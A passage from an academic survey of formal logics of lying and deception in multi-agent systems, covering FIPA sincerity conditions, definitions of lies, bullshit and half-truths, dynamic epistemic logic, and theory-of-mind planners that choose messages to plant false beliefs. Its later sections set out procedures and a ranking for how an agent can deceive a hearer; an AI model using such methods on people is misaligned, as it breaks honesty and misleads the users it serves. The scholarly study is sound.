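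Someone who wants to keep this definition of inform could try to explain hints outside it. Holmback, Greaves and Bradshaw (1998), in *Agent A, Can You Pass the Salt?*, propose adding a pragmatics to agent languages, an account of how the language relates to the context in which agents use it. Traum doubts that labels can get rid of indirect speech acts, because agents that know how other agents work could use a labelled message for an ulterior purpose, the others could notice, and a new convention could develop.

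### The sender's belief in a 2026 calculus

Researchers still build the sender's belief into the definition of a message. Mallick and Chebolu (2026), in *µACP*, present a calculus for agents on very small devices, where memory may be under 100 kilobytes. It has only four message types, called ping, tell, ask and observe, so the type takes up two bits. FIPA's inform becomes tell, which in the notation used here is

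TELL(s, b, p) = Bel_s p ∧ Inform(s, b, p).

The relevance condition has gone, but the sincerity condition remains.

The calculus also has rules for how a system of agents runs, and the rule for sending has no condition on belief. An agent may send any well-formed message within its limits on memory, bandwidth, processing and energy. The lying seller can therefore send tell with content p, and b will update its knowledge base when it receives the message, even though the formula that defines tell is false in this case.

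Mallick and Chebolu also leave out liars in their assumptions about failures. They allow fewer than half of the agents to crash or omit messages, but exclude Byzantine faults, in which an agent may do anything, including send false messages. They say covering these faults would require authenticated channels. But authentication would show only that a message came from s, and b would still not know whether s believed it.

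### Whether anyone can check

This gap between defining a message and running a system leads to the main objection to the view. Wooldridge (1998), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, considers what it would take for an independent observer to determine whether an agent conforms to a language's semantics. An observer who sees only messages can't do this for a sincerity condition. Suppose the observer has a complete record of what s sent, including an inform with the content p. A seller could have produced this record whether it believed p or ¬p. Any verdict based on the record alone must be the same in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

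A longer record provides evidence of whether s lied but doesn't settle the question. If s tells b that the car has never been in an accident, and an hour later tells another customer that it has, s may have lied to b or may have found the repair bill in between. An observer could, however, use the record to check whether s followed a rule to answer or refuse every question within a minute. Singh has also argued that agents can't check one another's states of mind, and concluded that messages should be defined by the public commitments they create.

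An observer who can read the seller's program is better placed to check whether it can ever send an inform in a state where the preconditions fail. No method can decide this for every program, since it is undecidable even whether an arbitrary program will reach a given line. But if the program has finitely many states, and there is an agreed way to read the agent's beliefs off each state, a model checker can search every reachable state for an insincere inform.

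Huget and Wooldridge (2004) applied model checking in this way to agents written in a version of MABLE, a programming language based on beliefs, desires and intentions. Wooldridge had earlier designed a communication language for this kind of checking in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (1999). Its semantics used techniques from the theory of reactive systems, which are programs that keep running and responding to their environment. He showed that a simple agent system conformed to this semantics. Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2011), in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication in an Agent-Oriented Programming*, also define messages for agents written in a particular programming language. If agents in a language have an explicit store of beliefs, Bel_s p can mean that p is in the store or follows from it.

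The agreed way of reading beliefs matters as much as the finite number of states. If an agent's beliefs are only implicit in how its program runs, an inspector has nothing to look up. An explicit store can also mislead. The seller's designer could give s one list labelled "beliefs" to consult before sending messages, and another to consult when deciding the lowest price to accept. If only the second list includes the accident, s will pass a check against the first while lying to every customer. To catch this, the inspector would have to work out which list guides the rest of s's behaviour.

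All this requires access to the code, which a dealer has little reason to give a buyer. Verification is therefore most practical for designers testing their own agents.

### Sincerity as a default

Defenders of the view can reply that cooperating agents don't need to verify sincerity, because they presume it unless they have evidence against it. FIPA's semantics did grow out of research on cooperation. *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals* offered an agent language called ARCOL and three "cooperative reaction protocols". The logic FIPA adopted came from Sadek's work, and Traum describes its use in a spoken dialogue system that answered queries from a knowledge base. Such a system normally has nothing to gain by lying to its users.

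Traum also describes an earlier theory by Perrault that makes sincerity an explicit default. One of its rules is that a speaker who utters a declarative sentence believes it, and another is that an agent who thinks somebody else believes something will come to believe it too. Contrary information overrides both rules, as it does Cohen and Levesque's default rule. But agents in Perrault's theory can only add beliefs, so nobody can change anybody's mind.

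Strangely, it also lets speakers convince themselves of anything they have no view on by saying it to someone. Suppose a seller who never looked into the car's history tells b that the car has never been in an accident. By default b believes the claim, the seller believes that b does, and so the seller comes to believe it too.

A better set of default rules could presumably avoid these problems, and b can presume Bel_s p without verifying it. The presumption is reasonable between two programs that schedule deliveries for the same company, but much less so between a buyer and a used-car dealer, whose interests conflict.

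Accepting the reply also means giving up the claim that an insincere inform is a misuse of the language. Under a definition that requires sincerity, a buyer b who finds the repair bill has to conclude that s never informed b that the car had been in no accidents. If sincerity is only a default, b can say that s did inform b of this, but didn't believe it. The lie is then an ordinary inform for which the presumption of sincerity was wrong.

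## The view that a lie is an ordinary message with a hidden state of mind

Several logicians and computer scientists treat a lie as an ordinary inform whose sender doesn't believe it. On this view, b can't detect the lie by examining the message, because what makes it a lie is the seller's state of mind. They leave the message as it is, drop the rule that its sender must be sincere, and define lying by what s says, what s believes and what s wants b to believe. Other combinations of the three define other kinds of dishonesty.

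One motive for this work is commerce. *A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2014) quotes a complaint that nobody can use ARCOL, one of the languages proposed to FIPA, where sincerity is in doubt, as in electronic commerce or any kind of negotiation.

### What philosophers require of a lie

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), no definition of lying is universally accepted. The most widely accepted one has four conditions: you make a statement, you address it to another person, you believe it is false, and you intend that person to believe it. Philosophers have disputed all four.

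First, the liar makes a statement, so a seller who wears a mechanic's overalls to look like an expert may be deceiving b but isn't lying. Some writers, including Ekman, also count withholding information as lying, which makes lying the same as intentional deception.

The second is that the liar believes the statement is false. Carson thinks it's enough that the liar doesn't believe it, or thinks it's probably false. Meibauer also counts a truthful statement as a lie if the speaker uses it to implicate something they believe is false, so he would count the seller's remark about the inspection as a lie. Others, such as Coleman and Kay, add that the statement must actually be false.

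The third condition is an addressee, usually understood as someone the speaker believes is a person. On that reading, you can't lie to a goldfish or a robot, but you can lie to a bank's staff by typing false answers into its cash machine. Similarly, s could lie to the human buyer through the software agent b, but not to b itself. Sakama and colleagues set this restriction aside and let both speaker and hearer be programs.

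The fourth condition, an intention to deceive, is the most controversial. Carson, Sorensen, Fallis, Saul and Stokke all reject it. In one of Carson's examples, a student tells a dean that he didn't cheat. He knows that the dean knows he did, but he denies it because the dean punishes only students who confess. Philosophers who keep the condition disagree about what the liar must intend. For Williams, the liar must intend the hearer to think that the speaker believes the statement, whether or not the hearer believes it. For Lackey, an intention to conceal information is enough. Chisholm and Feehan also require a breach of faith, so liars must think that the hearer is justified in trusting them. On this view, someone who falsely tells a robber "I have no money" isn't lying.

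The liar doesn't have to succeed. If Sophie says that she has no homework and Nicole doesn't believe her, Sophie has still lied.

Sakama's *Logical Definitions of Lying* (2011) translates twelve definitions from the philosophical literature into a single logic to compare them. The formulas below are the ones researchers on software agents have discussed most.

### Three definitions of lying

The shortest definition is O'Neill's, from 2003:

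Say_sb p ∧ Bel_s ¬p

O'Neill's Say already contains an intention, although this view of lying seems to leave intention out. In his logic, s communicates p to b exactly when it is common belief between them that s intends to do so and intends b to believe that s believes p. So every liar has the intention Int_s Bel_b Bel_s p, much as in Cohen and Levesque's theory.

Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, checked definitions like this against the four conditions and a fifth, that a definition of lying must not require the lie to succeed. He faulted O'Neill's definition because it doesn't require the liar to intend b to believe p itself. That seems harsh, since Williams requires only what O'Neill requires, and there are cases in which a liar could intend nothing more. Suppose b once owned this car and crashed it. The seller has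 worked this out from the papers, but b doesn't realise. When s says that the car has never been in an accident, s can't hope to convince b. But s can hope that b will think s believes it, and so won't suspect that s has recognised b. This case is adapted from one by the philosopher James Mahon, in which a crime boss tells an undercover FBI agent, whom he has identified, that there are no informants in his organisation.

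*Truth, Lies and Bullshit* (Caminada, 2009) defines lying as follows: s utters p and knows that p is false. The definition includes neither an addressee nor an intention. Heidenreich criticises both omissions, but he also replaces knowledge with belief when he restates the definition, which hides a bigger problem. In *Truth, Lies and BS*, a short version of the paper, Caminada says that he is using S5, the standard logic of knowledge, in which agents can know only what is true.

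Suppose the repair bill s found belongs to another car and this one has never been in an accident. The seller believes it has, and says p to fool b. Since p is true, s can't know ¬p and so hasn't lied. But s doesn't know p either, and Caminada defines bullshit as uttering something when you know neither that it's true nor that it's false. By this definition the seller is bullshitting, and so is an honest seller who has good evidence for p when p happens to be false.

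Caminada can avoid both results with a weaker notion of knowledge that he suggests later in the paper, on which you know p if you can defend an argument for it against criticism. The seller with the wrong bill then "knows" that there was an accident and is lying, while the honest seller "knows" that there wasn't. Bullshit also becomes a matter of degree. A seller who has seen one inspection certificate is bullshitting more than a seller who has also read the insurance records and can explain away an odd entry.

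The third definition appeared first in Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2010), in *A logical account of lying*:

Say_sb p ∧ Bel_s ¬p ∧ Int_s Bel_b p

Of the definitions of lying that Heidenreich assesses in modal logic (the logic of operators such as Bel and Int), only this one meets all five of his conditions. The 2014 paper keeps this definition and adds a second kind of lie, about truthfulness, which has Int_s Bel_b Bel_s p as its last clause and covers the buyer who crashed the car.

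Neither formula covers the bald-faced lie, in which s denies the accident for the recording while s and b both look at the repair bill. Sakama and colleagues prove that anyone who says p and intends b to believe it is either intentionally sincere, lying or intentionally bullshitting. Their logic can describe what s is doing (Say_sb p ∧ Bel_s ¬p), but the act fits none of these categories because s doesn't intend b to believe the denial. Caminada's simpler definition counts the denial as a lie.

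### Bullshit, silence and half-truths

The idea of bullshit comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who thought its essence was indifference to how things really are. Sakama and colleagues define it as saying p while believing neither p nor ¬p. So a seller who says the car has never been in an accident, but never looked into its history, is bullshitting. If the seller also intends the buyer to believe the claim, the bullshit is intentional.

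Caminada points out that how people are paid affects which kind of dishonesty tempts them. A financial adviser on commission has a reason to lie or mislead, because some conclusions earn the adviser more than others. An adviser who charges by the hour only needs to seem knowledgeable, and can do that equally well by recommending p or ¬p.

Two statements that are each bullshit can together make a lie. Suppose s knows that a previous owner replaced the clutch or the brakes, but not both, and s has no idea which. If s says "The clutch is new" and "The brakes are new", each statement is bullshit. But s believes that they are not both true, so if s wants b to believe both, s is lying about the conjunction. Agents in this logic cannot bullshit about their own beliefs, because they always know what they believe.

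To withhold a fact is to believe it, not say it, and intend the hearer not to believe it. In an earlier version that Heidenreich reports, the speaker had to intend the hearer to believe the opposite. The later version also covers a seller who conceals an accident but would be content for the buyer to remain undecided about it. Neither version has a condition about whether the speaker owes the hearer the information, so a seller who conceals an accident and a householder who won't tell a burglar where the jewellery is are both withholding. Sakama and colleagues acknowledge that their logic cannot express such obligations.

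A half-truth is a true statement that the speaker hopes will lead the hearer to a false conclusion. In the table, r again stands for "the car passed its inspection last month".

| Notion | Formula | At the car dealer's |
|---|---|---|
| Lie (O'Neill) | Say_sb p ∧ Bel_s ¬p, where Say implies Int_s Bel_b Bel_s p | s has seen the repair bill and says p |
| Lie (Caminada) | s utters p ∧ Know_s ¬p | The same, but only if the car really was in an accident |
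| Lie (Sakama and colleagues) | Say_sb p ∧ Bel_s ¬p ∧ Int_s Bel_b p | s has seen the bill, says p and wants b to believe it |
| Lie about truthfulness (Sakama and colleagues) | Say_sb p ∧ Bel_s ¬p ∧ Int_s Bel_b Bel_s p | s says p to the buyer who crashed the car |
| Bullshit (Caminada) | s utters p ∧ ¬Know_s p ∧ ¬Know_s ¬p | s never looked into the car's history and says p |
| Bullshit (Sakama and colleagues) | Say_sb p ∧ ¬Bel_s p ∧ ¬Bel_s ¬p | The same |
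| Withholding ¬p (Sakama and colleagues) | ¬Say_sb ¬p ∧ Bel_s ¬p ∧ Int_s ¬Bel_b ¬p | s keeps quiet about the accident and hopes b won't find out |
| Half-truth (Sakama and colleagues) | Say_sb r ∧ Bel_s r ∧ Int_s Bel_b r ∧ ¬Bel_s Bel_b p ∧ Bel_s Bel_b (r → p) ∧ Bel_s ¬p ∧ ¬Say_sb ¬p ∧ Int_s Bel_b p | "It passed its inspection last month" |

Some of these categories overlap. Sakama and colleagues prove that anyone who lies by saying p also withholds ¬p. This is because nobody in their logic can say both p and ¬p, and anyone who intends the hearer to believe p also intends the hearer not to believe ¬p. Every half-truth also involves withholding. But a lie cannot also be bullshit or a half-truth.

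### Which dishonesty to prefer

Sakama and colleagues also rank the categories. They advise a speaker to prefer half-truths to withholding, withholding to bullshit, and bullshit to lies, whenever the preferred option will achieve the speaker's aim. They also advise keeping lies, bullshit and withholding as small as possible. A seller who can sell the car by lying about the accident shouldn't lie about the tyres as well, because b might catch the extra lie and s has to remember it.

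They offer these rules as norms, and don't prove them. They do write them in their logic, starting from the idea of a lie with an objective. Let g be "this car is worth the asking price". The seller lies about p to achieve g when

Int_s Bel_b g ∧ ¬Bel_s Bel_b g ∧ Bel_s Bel_b (p → g) ∧ Bel_s ¬p ∧ Say_sb p.

Here s may want b to believe p only as a means to something else. Their example is a woman who tells a telephone salesperson that she has something on the stove, only so that he will think she can't talk.

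Write L for this lie and H for a half-truth with the same objective. The rule that prefers half-truths is then

Bel_s (L → Bel_b g) ∧ Bel_s (H → Bel_b g) → ¬L.

In other words, if s believes that either would work, s does not lie. But as written, the rule forbids nothing. Suppose s is lying and believes the lie works. Agents in this logic who lie always believe that they are lying, so s believes L and therefore Bel_b g. This contradicts L, which includes ¬Bel_s Bel_b g. So ¬L follows from the first condition alone, whether or not a half-truth was available, and even an agent that lies at every opportunity obeys the rule. The other eight rules have the same flaw.

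The flaw arises because the logic cannot represent time. The clause ¬Bel_s Bel_b g should describe s's beliefs before the remark, and Bel_b g should describe b's beliefs after it. Sakama and colleagues say that a temporal or dynamic logic would better represent how a hearer's beliefs change. Their advice still makes sense as stated in English, but the formulas don't express it.

A program could apply a similar ranking in another way. Heidenreich describes a 2012 presentation in which Sakama gives an agent a knowledge base and a stock of disinformation, meaning statements that the knowledge base contradicts or leaves open. To argue for a goal, the agent can ignore some of its knowledge and add some disinformation. It is withholding if it adds nothing, bullshitting if it adds only statements that its knowledge leaves open, and lying if it adds anything that its knowledge contradicts. Suppose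 the seller knows that a car that passed its inspection is sound unless it has been in an accident, and that this car passed but has been in one. The seller can argue that the car is sound just by ignoring the accident, without adding any disinformation.

The ranking is also open to question, because b might prefer silence to a half-truth. Sakama and colleagues put half-truths above withholding because a half-truth gives the hearer a true belief, and they add that telling more of the truth eases the speaker's conscience. But if s says nothing about the car's condition, b may stay undecided and pay for an independent check, which b may not bother to do after hearing about the inspection.

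They suggest that the ranking could help agents decide how far to trust each other. Someone who uses half-truths may still be unwilling to lie, while a liar is presumably willing to do anything milder. The second inference is reasonable, but the first is weak if agents follow the advice. A seller who is willing to lie will still use a half-truth whenever one is enough, so if b catches s in a half-truth, b learns little about whether s would lie when only a lie would work.

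### The inspection and the odometers

The half-truth formula fits the remark about the inspection well. The seller says r, believes it and wants b to believe it. The seller also believes ¬p, doesn't mention the accident, and expects b to infer p from r. FIPA's inform covered only r and had no way to represent the seller's intention about p.

The formula is less accurate about how b gets from r to p. Caminada compares this kind of deception to telling someone that Tweety is a bird without adding that Tweety is a penguin. The hearer concludes that Tweety can fly, but would withdraw that conclusion on learning more. Yet if Bel_b (r → p) holds, b also believes that p follows from r together with anything else, such as "and the front wing is new". Sakama and colleagues say that adding a second truth can spoil a half-truth. They are right about buyers, but under their formula the combination is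 still a half-truth as long as s sincerely wants b to believe the second truth as well and the two truths together don't entail ¬p.

Their 2010 formula, which they then called deception, did better. In Heidenreich's rendering, b infers p from r unless b already believes ¬p, and s must believe that b does not already believe ¬p. The condition on s's belief fails if s expects the new wing to give the accident away.

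The advice to have the mileage checked is harder to represent. Say applies to statements, so suppose we treat the advice as the statement "It is wise to check the mileage next door" and call it m. Whether m is a half-truth depends on what s thinks about q, the claim that the dealer next door turns back odometers. If s believes q is false, m can satisfy every clause of the formula. If s believes q is true, m can't, because the speaker of a half-truth must intend to convey a conclusion that the speaker thinks is false. In that case, s has sincerely said one thing to convey another, and none of the definitions of dishonesty applies because s believes both.

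Even when the formula does apply, it misses what makes the remark an insinuation. Suppose s thinks the dealer next door is honest, but knows that a customer once accused him of turning back odometers. Compare two things s might say:

- "If you buy next door, have the mileage checked."
- "A customer accused him of turning back odometers. I want you to draw the obvious conclusion."

Both remarks are half-truths, in which s says something true, believes ¬q, keeps quiet about that belief and expects b to infer q. But s could plausibly deny having meant q by the first remark and not by the second. The formula doesn't capture this difference because it describes what s wants b to conclude, but not whether s could explain the words another way.

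### A lie that turns out true

Icard and colleagues, who relax FIPA's sincerity condition, need much less machinery. They test the content of an inform against the speaker's beliefs and then against the facts, which gives four types:

| | Content true | Content false |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker believes it | objective truth | erroneous truth |
| Speaker does not believe it | erroneous lie | objective lie |

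In their version of Sartre's *The Wall*, the prisoner Pablo lies twice about where his comrade Ramon is hiding. He first says that Ramon is in Madrid. He doesn't believe this and it is false, so it is an objective lie. The interrogators don't find it credible, so they don't look there. Pablo then says that Ramon is in the cemetery. He doesn't believe this either, but it happens to be true, so it is an erroneous lie. The interrogators find it credible, search the cemetery and kill Ramon.

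Under most of the definitions above, Pablo lied both times, because O'Neill and Sakama and colleagues require only that he believe his statement is false, not that it be false. But under Caminada's first definition, his answer about the cemetery is bullshit, because he couldn't know that Ramon was somewhere else.

The framework's main purpose is to compare moral theories, and some of them differ on the two lies. A Kantian ban on dishonesty condemns both, while a utilitarian who judges by actual results accepts the Madrid lie and rejects the cemetery lie, though the results don't affect whether Pablo lied.

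Icard and colleagues say that the mismatch between belief and content is a proxy, and that they don't represent an intention to deceive. This makes their test easy to program, since it only has to look up the content in a list of beliefs, and they can leave aside whether artificial agents have intentions at all. The test also counts bald-faced lies as lies, but it would count a joke as a lie too if somebody sent it as an inform.

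The test also can't distinguish disbelief from having no opinion, because the program treats anything missing from the speaker's beliefs as something the speaker thinks is false. A seller who never looked into the car's history would count as lying whether they said it had been in an accident or said it hadn't. Icard and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents them from expressing bullshit. The test classifies the remark about the inspection as an objective truth, the same as an honest seller's, because it checks only r and the deception is about p.

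### Where the hearer comes in

All these definitions are mainly about the speaker. In the formula for lying, b appears only as the addressee and inside the seller's intention, so the formula can hold whether or not b believes the seller. That is right for lying, since a lie doesn't have to succeed, but it means the formula can't explain how anyone is deceived.

O'Neill has a separate definition of deception, Int_s Bel_b p ∧ Bel_s ¬p ∧ Bel_b p, which does include the result that b believes p. But it doesn't require s to do anything. If b read in an old advertisement that the car had never been in an accident, and s is glad of it, then by this definition s has deceived b. Sakama and colleagues find this odd and sketch an alternative in which s deceives b if the lie causes b to believe p.

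*The Many Faces of Deception* (Sakama and Caminada, 2010) uses a logic of action to develop the idea of causing a belief. As Heidenreich sets out its definitions, deception has eight forms, because the deceiver can either speak or keep quiet, and either can have any of four effects. The hearer may start to believe something false, go on believing it, give up a true belief, or never acquire one. A seller who keeps quiet while b assumes that the car is undamaged deceives b by letting b go on believing something false.

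This gives a fuller list of results but still doesn't explain them. Saying that a lie caused b to believe p doesn't explain why b trusted s, what b would have done with a contrary report from a mechanic, or what b believes about s after finding the repair bill. To explain these things, the model must give b its own beliefs and a rule for changing them when a message arrives. van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues take this approach in *On the Logic of Lying*. They treat a lie as an action that changes the hearer's beliefs, and they don't model the liar's intention.

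## The view that deception lies in what a message does to the hearer's beliefs

A model with a rule for how messages change b's beliefs doesn't need a separate act of lying. The seller sends an ordinary message, the rule changes b's beliefs as it would for an honest one, and b ends up with a false belief. Logicians have developed this approach in dynamic epistemic logic, which treats a message as an operation that turns one state of everybody's beliefs into another. Researchers in planning start with the belief an agent wants the hearer to have, and the agent searches for a message that will produce it.

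### Beliefs as possible worlds

The logic represents beliefs with a set of possible worlds, or ways things might be, and arrows between them. If b has an arrow from world w to world v, then b considers v possible when w is the real world. In w, b believes p if p is true in every world b's arrows from w lead to. These arrows needn't lead back to w, so b can be wrong.

The car sale needs only two worlds. In the crash world, which is the real one, the car has been in an accident. In the clean world it hasn't, so p is true only there. The seller knows the car's history, so s's only arrow from each world leads back to that world. The buyer doesn't know it, so b has arrows from each world to both. So s believes ¬p, and b believes neither p nor ¬p but believes that s knows which is true.

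Logicians usually assume, as FIPA does, that agents have consistent beliefs and know what they do and don't believe. *Hypergraph Semantics for Doxastic Logics* (van Ditmarsch, Gomes and colleagues, 2025) lists both among the common axioms for belief. Consistency means that every agent has at least one arrow from every world, a condition that lies can break.

### Telling the truth, lying and bluffing

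van Ditmarsch, in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, distinguishes three ways for s to announce p, according to what s believes beforehand:

- Truthful: Bel_s p
- Lying: Bel_s ¬p
- Bluffing: ¬Bel_s p ∧ ¬Bel_s ¬p

Every announcement by a speaker with consistent beliefs is exactly one of truthful, lying or bluffing. Bluffing is what Sakama and colleagues call bullshit. A truthful announcement can be false, since the speaker may be mistaken. Van Ditmarsch considers requiring that the hearer find the lie believable, but decides against it because a liar may not know whether the hearer does. He also deliberately leaves out the liar's intention. A seller who wants to fool the hearer and one who says false things out of habit are therefore both lying, and their lies have the same effect.

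All three announcements also have the same effect when the hearer trusts the speaker completely. The speaker's arrows don't change, and the hearer loses every arrow that leads to a world where the speaker doesn't believe p. So the speaker knows which of the three announcements they are making, while the hearer takes it to be truthful.

A message type for lying would instead remove b's arrows to worlds where s doesn't believe ¬p, because b would see the label. Only the crash world would be left.

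Earlier logics of this kind didn't include the speaker among the agents. Van Ditmarsch compares the outside source of their announcements to a god who only tells the truth or a devil who only lies. Neither can bluff, because neither is ever uncertain. We can't model the seller's lie by having the devil announce "s believes p", because everyone in the model accepts what the devil announces, including s, who already believes ¬p and would end up with inconsistent beliefs. For s to lie without believing the lie, the model must update s's beliefs differently from b's.

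### Three kinds of buyer

Suppose b is undecided and s says, "It has never been in an accident." The seller believes p only in the clean world, so b loses both arrows that lead to the crash world. The crash world is still the real one, but b's only arrow from it now leads to the clean world. So b believes p, believes that s believes p, and even believes that p is now common belief between them. The seller's arrows haven't changed, so s still believes ¬p and can tell that the lie has worked.

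Now suppose b has heard about the accident and already believes ¬p, so b's only arrow from the crash world leads back to it. The outcome depends on how b handles messages that contradict b's beliefs.

A credulous buyer accepts the message anyway and loses that arrow, leaving none. Since b believes whatever is true in every world that b's arrows lead to, having no arrows means that b believes everything, including both p and ¬p. Van Ditmarsch mentions the film *The Invention of Lying*, in which people believe whatever they heard last, even when it contradicts what they can see. Those people can go on to believe the next thing they hear, but b can't recover, because these updates only remove arrows.

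A sceptical buyer b rejects any message that contradicts b's beliefs and accepts the rest, so b keeps the arrow and still believes ¬p. Because b believes that the seller s knows about the accident, b concludes that s is lying. If b had thought that s sincerely believed the car was undamaged, b would have taken the remark as an honest mistake.

To model a belief-revising buyer b, we rank the worlds by how plausible b finds them, and b believes whatever is true in the most plausible ones. Suppose b finds the crash world more plausible but hasn't ruled out the clean one. The buyer also ranks the possible explanations of s's message, with truth-telling the most plausible, then bluffing, then lying. When b combines the two rankings, the ranking of explanations takes priority and the earlier ranking of worlds only breaks ties. By saying p, s would be telling the truth in the clean world and lying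 in the crash world, so the clean world becomes the most plausible and b switches from believing ¬p to believing p.

| Buyer | If b was undecided | If b believed ¬p |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | Believes p | Believes everything |
| Sceptical | Believes p | Still believes ¬p, and thinks s is lying |
| Belief-revising | Believes p | Gives up ¬p and believes p |

The three buyers respond to the lie in the same way if they were undecided, but they differ again if they later find the repair bill, which we can treat as a reliable outside announcement of ¬p. The credulous buyer's only arrow now leads to the clean world. The bill removes that arrow, and this buyer then believes everything. The sceptical buyer rejects the bill because it contradicts the seller's lie. Only the belief-revising buyer reacts sensibly. The bill rules out the clean world, so b falls back on the crash world, in which s was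 lying, and learns about both the accident and the lie.

But the belief-revising buyer is easy to manipulate. A new message overrides b's old ranking, however strongly b held it, unless b has completely ruled out the message's content. If three mechanics tell b about the accident and then s denies it, b believes s. Van Ditmarsch acknowledges that his agents either believe a lie completely or don't believe it at all, and that repeated reports don't make them more confident.

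In the two-world model, if b already believes ¬p, then s believes that b does, so the seller's denial is a bald-faced lie. It still counts as a lie under van Ditmarsch's condition, which requires only Bel_s ¬p. To model a seller who hopes to be believed, we have to add worlds in which b is undecided and let s be unsure which kind of world is real. Van Ditmarsch's logic for sceptical hearers allows for this, and the liar may still not know afterwards whether the lie worked.

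Bluffing also requires extra worlds, because in the two-world model s always knows the car's history. A seller who never checked the history can bluff successfully only if b thinks that s may have checked it. Otherwise, b considers no world possible in which s believes p, and a credulous buyer, even an undecided one, ends up believing everything.

### Lies that come true, and lies nobody can believe

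Defining a successful lie as one that the hearer believes works for "the car has never been in an accident", but not for statements about the hearer's own beliefs.

Suppose b is undecided about p and s says, "This car has never been in an accident, and you don't believe that," which is p ∧ ¬Bel_b p. This is a lie because s believes that p is false. b takes s to be sincere, loses the arrows to the crash world, and comes to believe p, which is the false belief s wanted b to have. But b also knows what b believes, so b now thinks that the second half of the statement is false and therefore disbelieves the whole statement.

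Nobody with consistent beliefs who knows what they believe could believe this statement about themselves. It resembles Moore's paradox, with the hearer's belief in place of the speaker's. Even if the car were undamaged and s said this honestly, the statement would become false as soon as b accepted it. Van Ditmarsch therefore counts the lie as successful if b comes to believe p, even if b doesn't believe the whole statement.

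Changing "and" to "or" has the opposite effect. Suppose the seller s says, "Either this car has never been in an accident, or you believe it hasn't." In the crash world, with b undecided, both halves are false. But the statement is true in the clean world, so b keeps the arrows to that world and loses the others. b now believes p, so telling the lie has made its second half, and therefore the whole statement, true.

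Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang (2016), in *True Lies*, study statements like this. Most of their models leave out the speaker, so they count any false announcement as a lie. They show that "p or you believe p" always comes true when someone announces it falsely. "You believe p" does too, but only in a rather degenerate way. A credulous buyer who is undecided about p knows that the statement is false, so accepting it leads to believing everything, including p. The paper therefore focuses particularly on lies that the hearer considers possible. For a single hearer, it gives a test that determines from a statement's form whether such a lie must come true.

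Lies about the car itself never come true in this way, because an announcement only changes beliefs. Even if the seller convinces everyone in town that the car has never been in an accident, the claim is still false.

A lie can come true because of how the hearer responds. In one of van Ditmarsch's examples, Anne and Bill each have a whole number, which may be zero. The numbers differ by one, and each player knows only their own. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. Anne says truthfully that she doesn't know Bill's number, which tells Bill that she doesn't have 0. Bill then lies and says that he knows hers. Anne reasons that he must have 1, because with 1 he could now work out that she has 2, but with 3 he couldn't tell whether she has 2 or 4. So she announces, wrongly, that she knows his number. She couldn't have concluded this if she had 4, so Bill learns that she has 2, and his earlier claim to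 know her number is now true.

In this puzzle the numbers stay the same, but Ågotnes and colleagues also describe a case where the facts change. Yingtai and Shanbo will each go to a party only if they believe the other is going, and at first neither plans to. Their friend Mei privately tells each of them that the other is going. Both then decide to go, which makes the lies come true. Modelling this case requires messages that only one agent receives and operations that change facts as well as beliefs.

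### Planning what the hearer will conclude

The logic describes what a message does once s has chosen it, but not how s chooses it. Programs that plan what to say have traditionally given each speech act its own preconditions and effects. *Sarcasm, Deception, and Stating the Obvious* (Field and Ramsay, 2004) instead describes a planner that uses one linguistic act for every utterance. The act has almost no effects of its own, and its precondition can always be proved, so an agent can use it to say anything. Everything else depends on what the speaker and hearer believe about each other. The planner works this out with a theorem prover that reasons about beliefs, guided by "speaker maxims" for planning deceptions and implicatures and "hearer maxims" for recognising them. Field and Ramsay use it to model lying, bluffing, sarcasm and stating the obvious, including attempts that fail.

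A speaker who says something they disbelieve may be lying or being sarcastic, depending on how they expect the hearer to take it. Suppose the car's door has a dent and s tells b, "The bodywork is perfect", which s believes is false. If s thinks that b hasn't noticed the dent, s can expect b to take the remark at face value, and s is lying. If they are both looking at the dent, s can expect b to realise that s doesn't mean it and look for another point, and s is being sarcastic. If t stands for "the bodywork is perfect", the two cases differ in whether s believes that b believes that s disbelieves t, written Bel_s Bel_b Bel_s ¬t.

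This also explains how the lie and the sarcasm can each fail. If b saw the dent the night before, the lie would not work. If b is short-sighted, b may take the sarcasm as a sincere claim about the car.

I doubt that nested beliefs are enough to separate lying from sarcasm, though, because bald-faced lies seem to fit the pattern for sarcasm. When s denies the accident for a recording while b looks at the repair bill, s disbelieves the denial and believes that b knows this. But s isn't being sarcastic. Instead, s wants the recording to contain a denial, and we can't see this from what s and b believe about each other's beliefs.

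Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019) make the deceiver's model of the hearer explicit in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*. "Theory of mind" here means an agent's model of what another agent believes and how it reasons. The deceiver uses this model to simulate how the hearer will respond to a message before sending it. Applied to the car sale, the method looks roughly like this:

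1. The seller chooses a belief for b to end up with, here p, which s believes is false.
2. The seller picks a possible message and considers whether b would accept it from s.
3. If so, s adds the message to a copy of what s thinks b believes.
4. The seller applies the rules of inference that s thinks b uses, and checks whether p follows.
5. If p follows, s sends the message. Otherwise, s tries another.

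If s thinks b won't trust a dealer who simply denies an accident, s will reject the message p at step 2. "It passed its inspection last month" may do better, because b can check it. If s also thinks b reasons that a car that passes its inspection hasn't been in an accident, the simulation ends with b believing p, and s sends the true message. The method doesn't need separate procedures for lies and misleading truths.

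To deceive b, s needs to know what b already believes, how b draws conclusions, and what b will accept from s. A mistake about any of these can ruin the plan. If b knows that inspectors only check the brakes and lights, the remark about the inspection won't lead b to believe p. Sarkadi and colleagues allow for uncertainty about the hearer and draw on two theories of human deception from communication research, Information Manipulation Theory 2 and Interpersonal Deception Theory.

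A further difficulty arises if b thinks about why s is saying something. Suppose b asks about accidents and s talks about the inspection. A simulation that only adds the inspection to b's beliefs won't predict that b will wonder why s didn't answer the question. To predict this, s needs a model of b that includes b's model of s.

### What happens to hints

This approach handles misleading truths well. Let r again be "the car passed its inspection last month". Suppose b considers various combinations of r and p possible, but not the real one, in which the car passed and had been in an accident. When s truthfully announces r, b loses the arrows to worlds where r is false. In all the remaining worlds p is true, so b comes to believe p, which is false. In the model, this false belief comes from b's earlier assumption about inspections, which s exploited.

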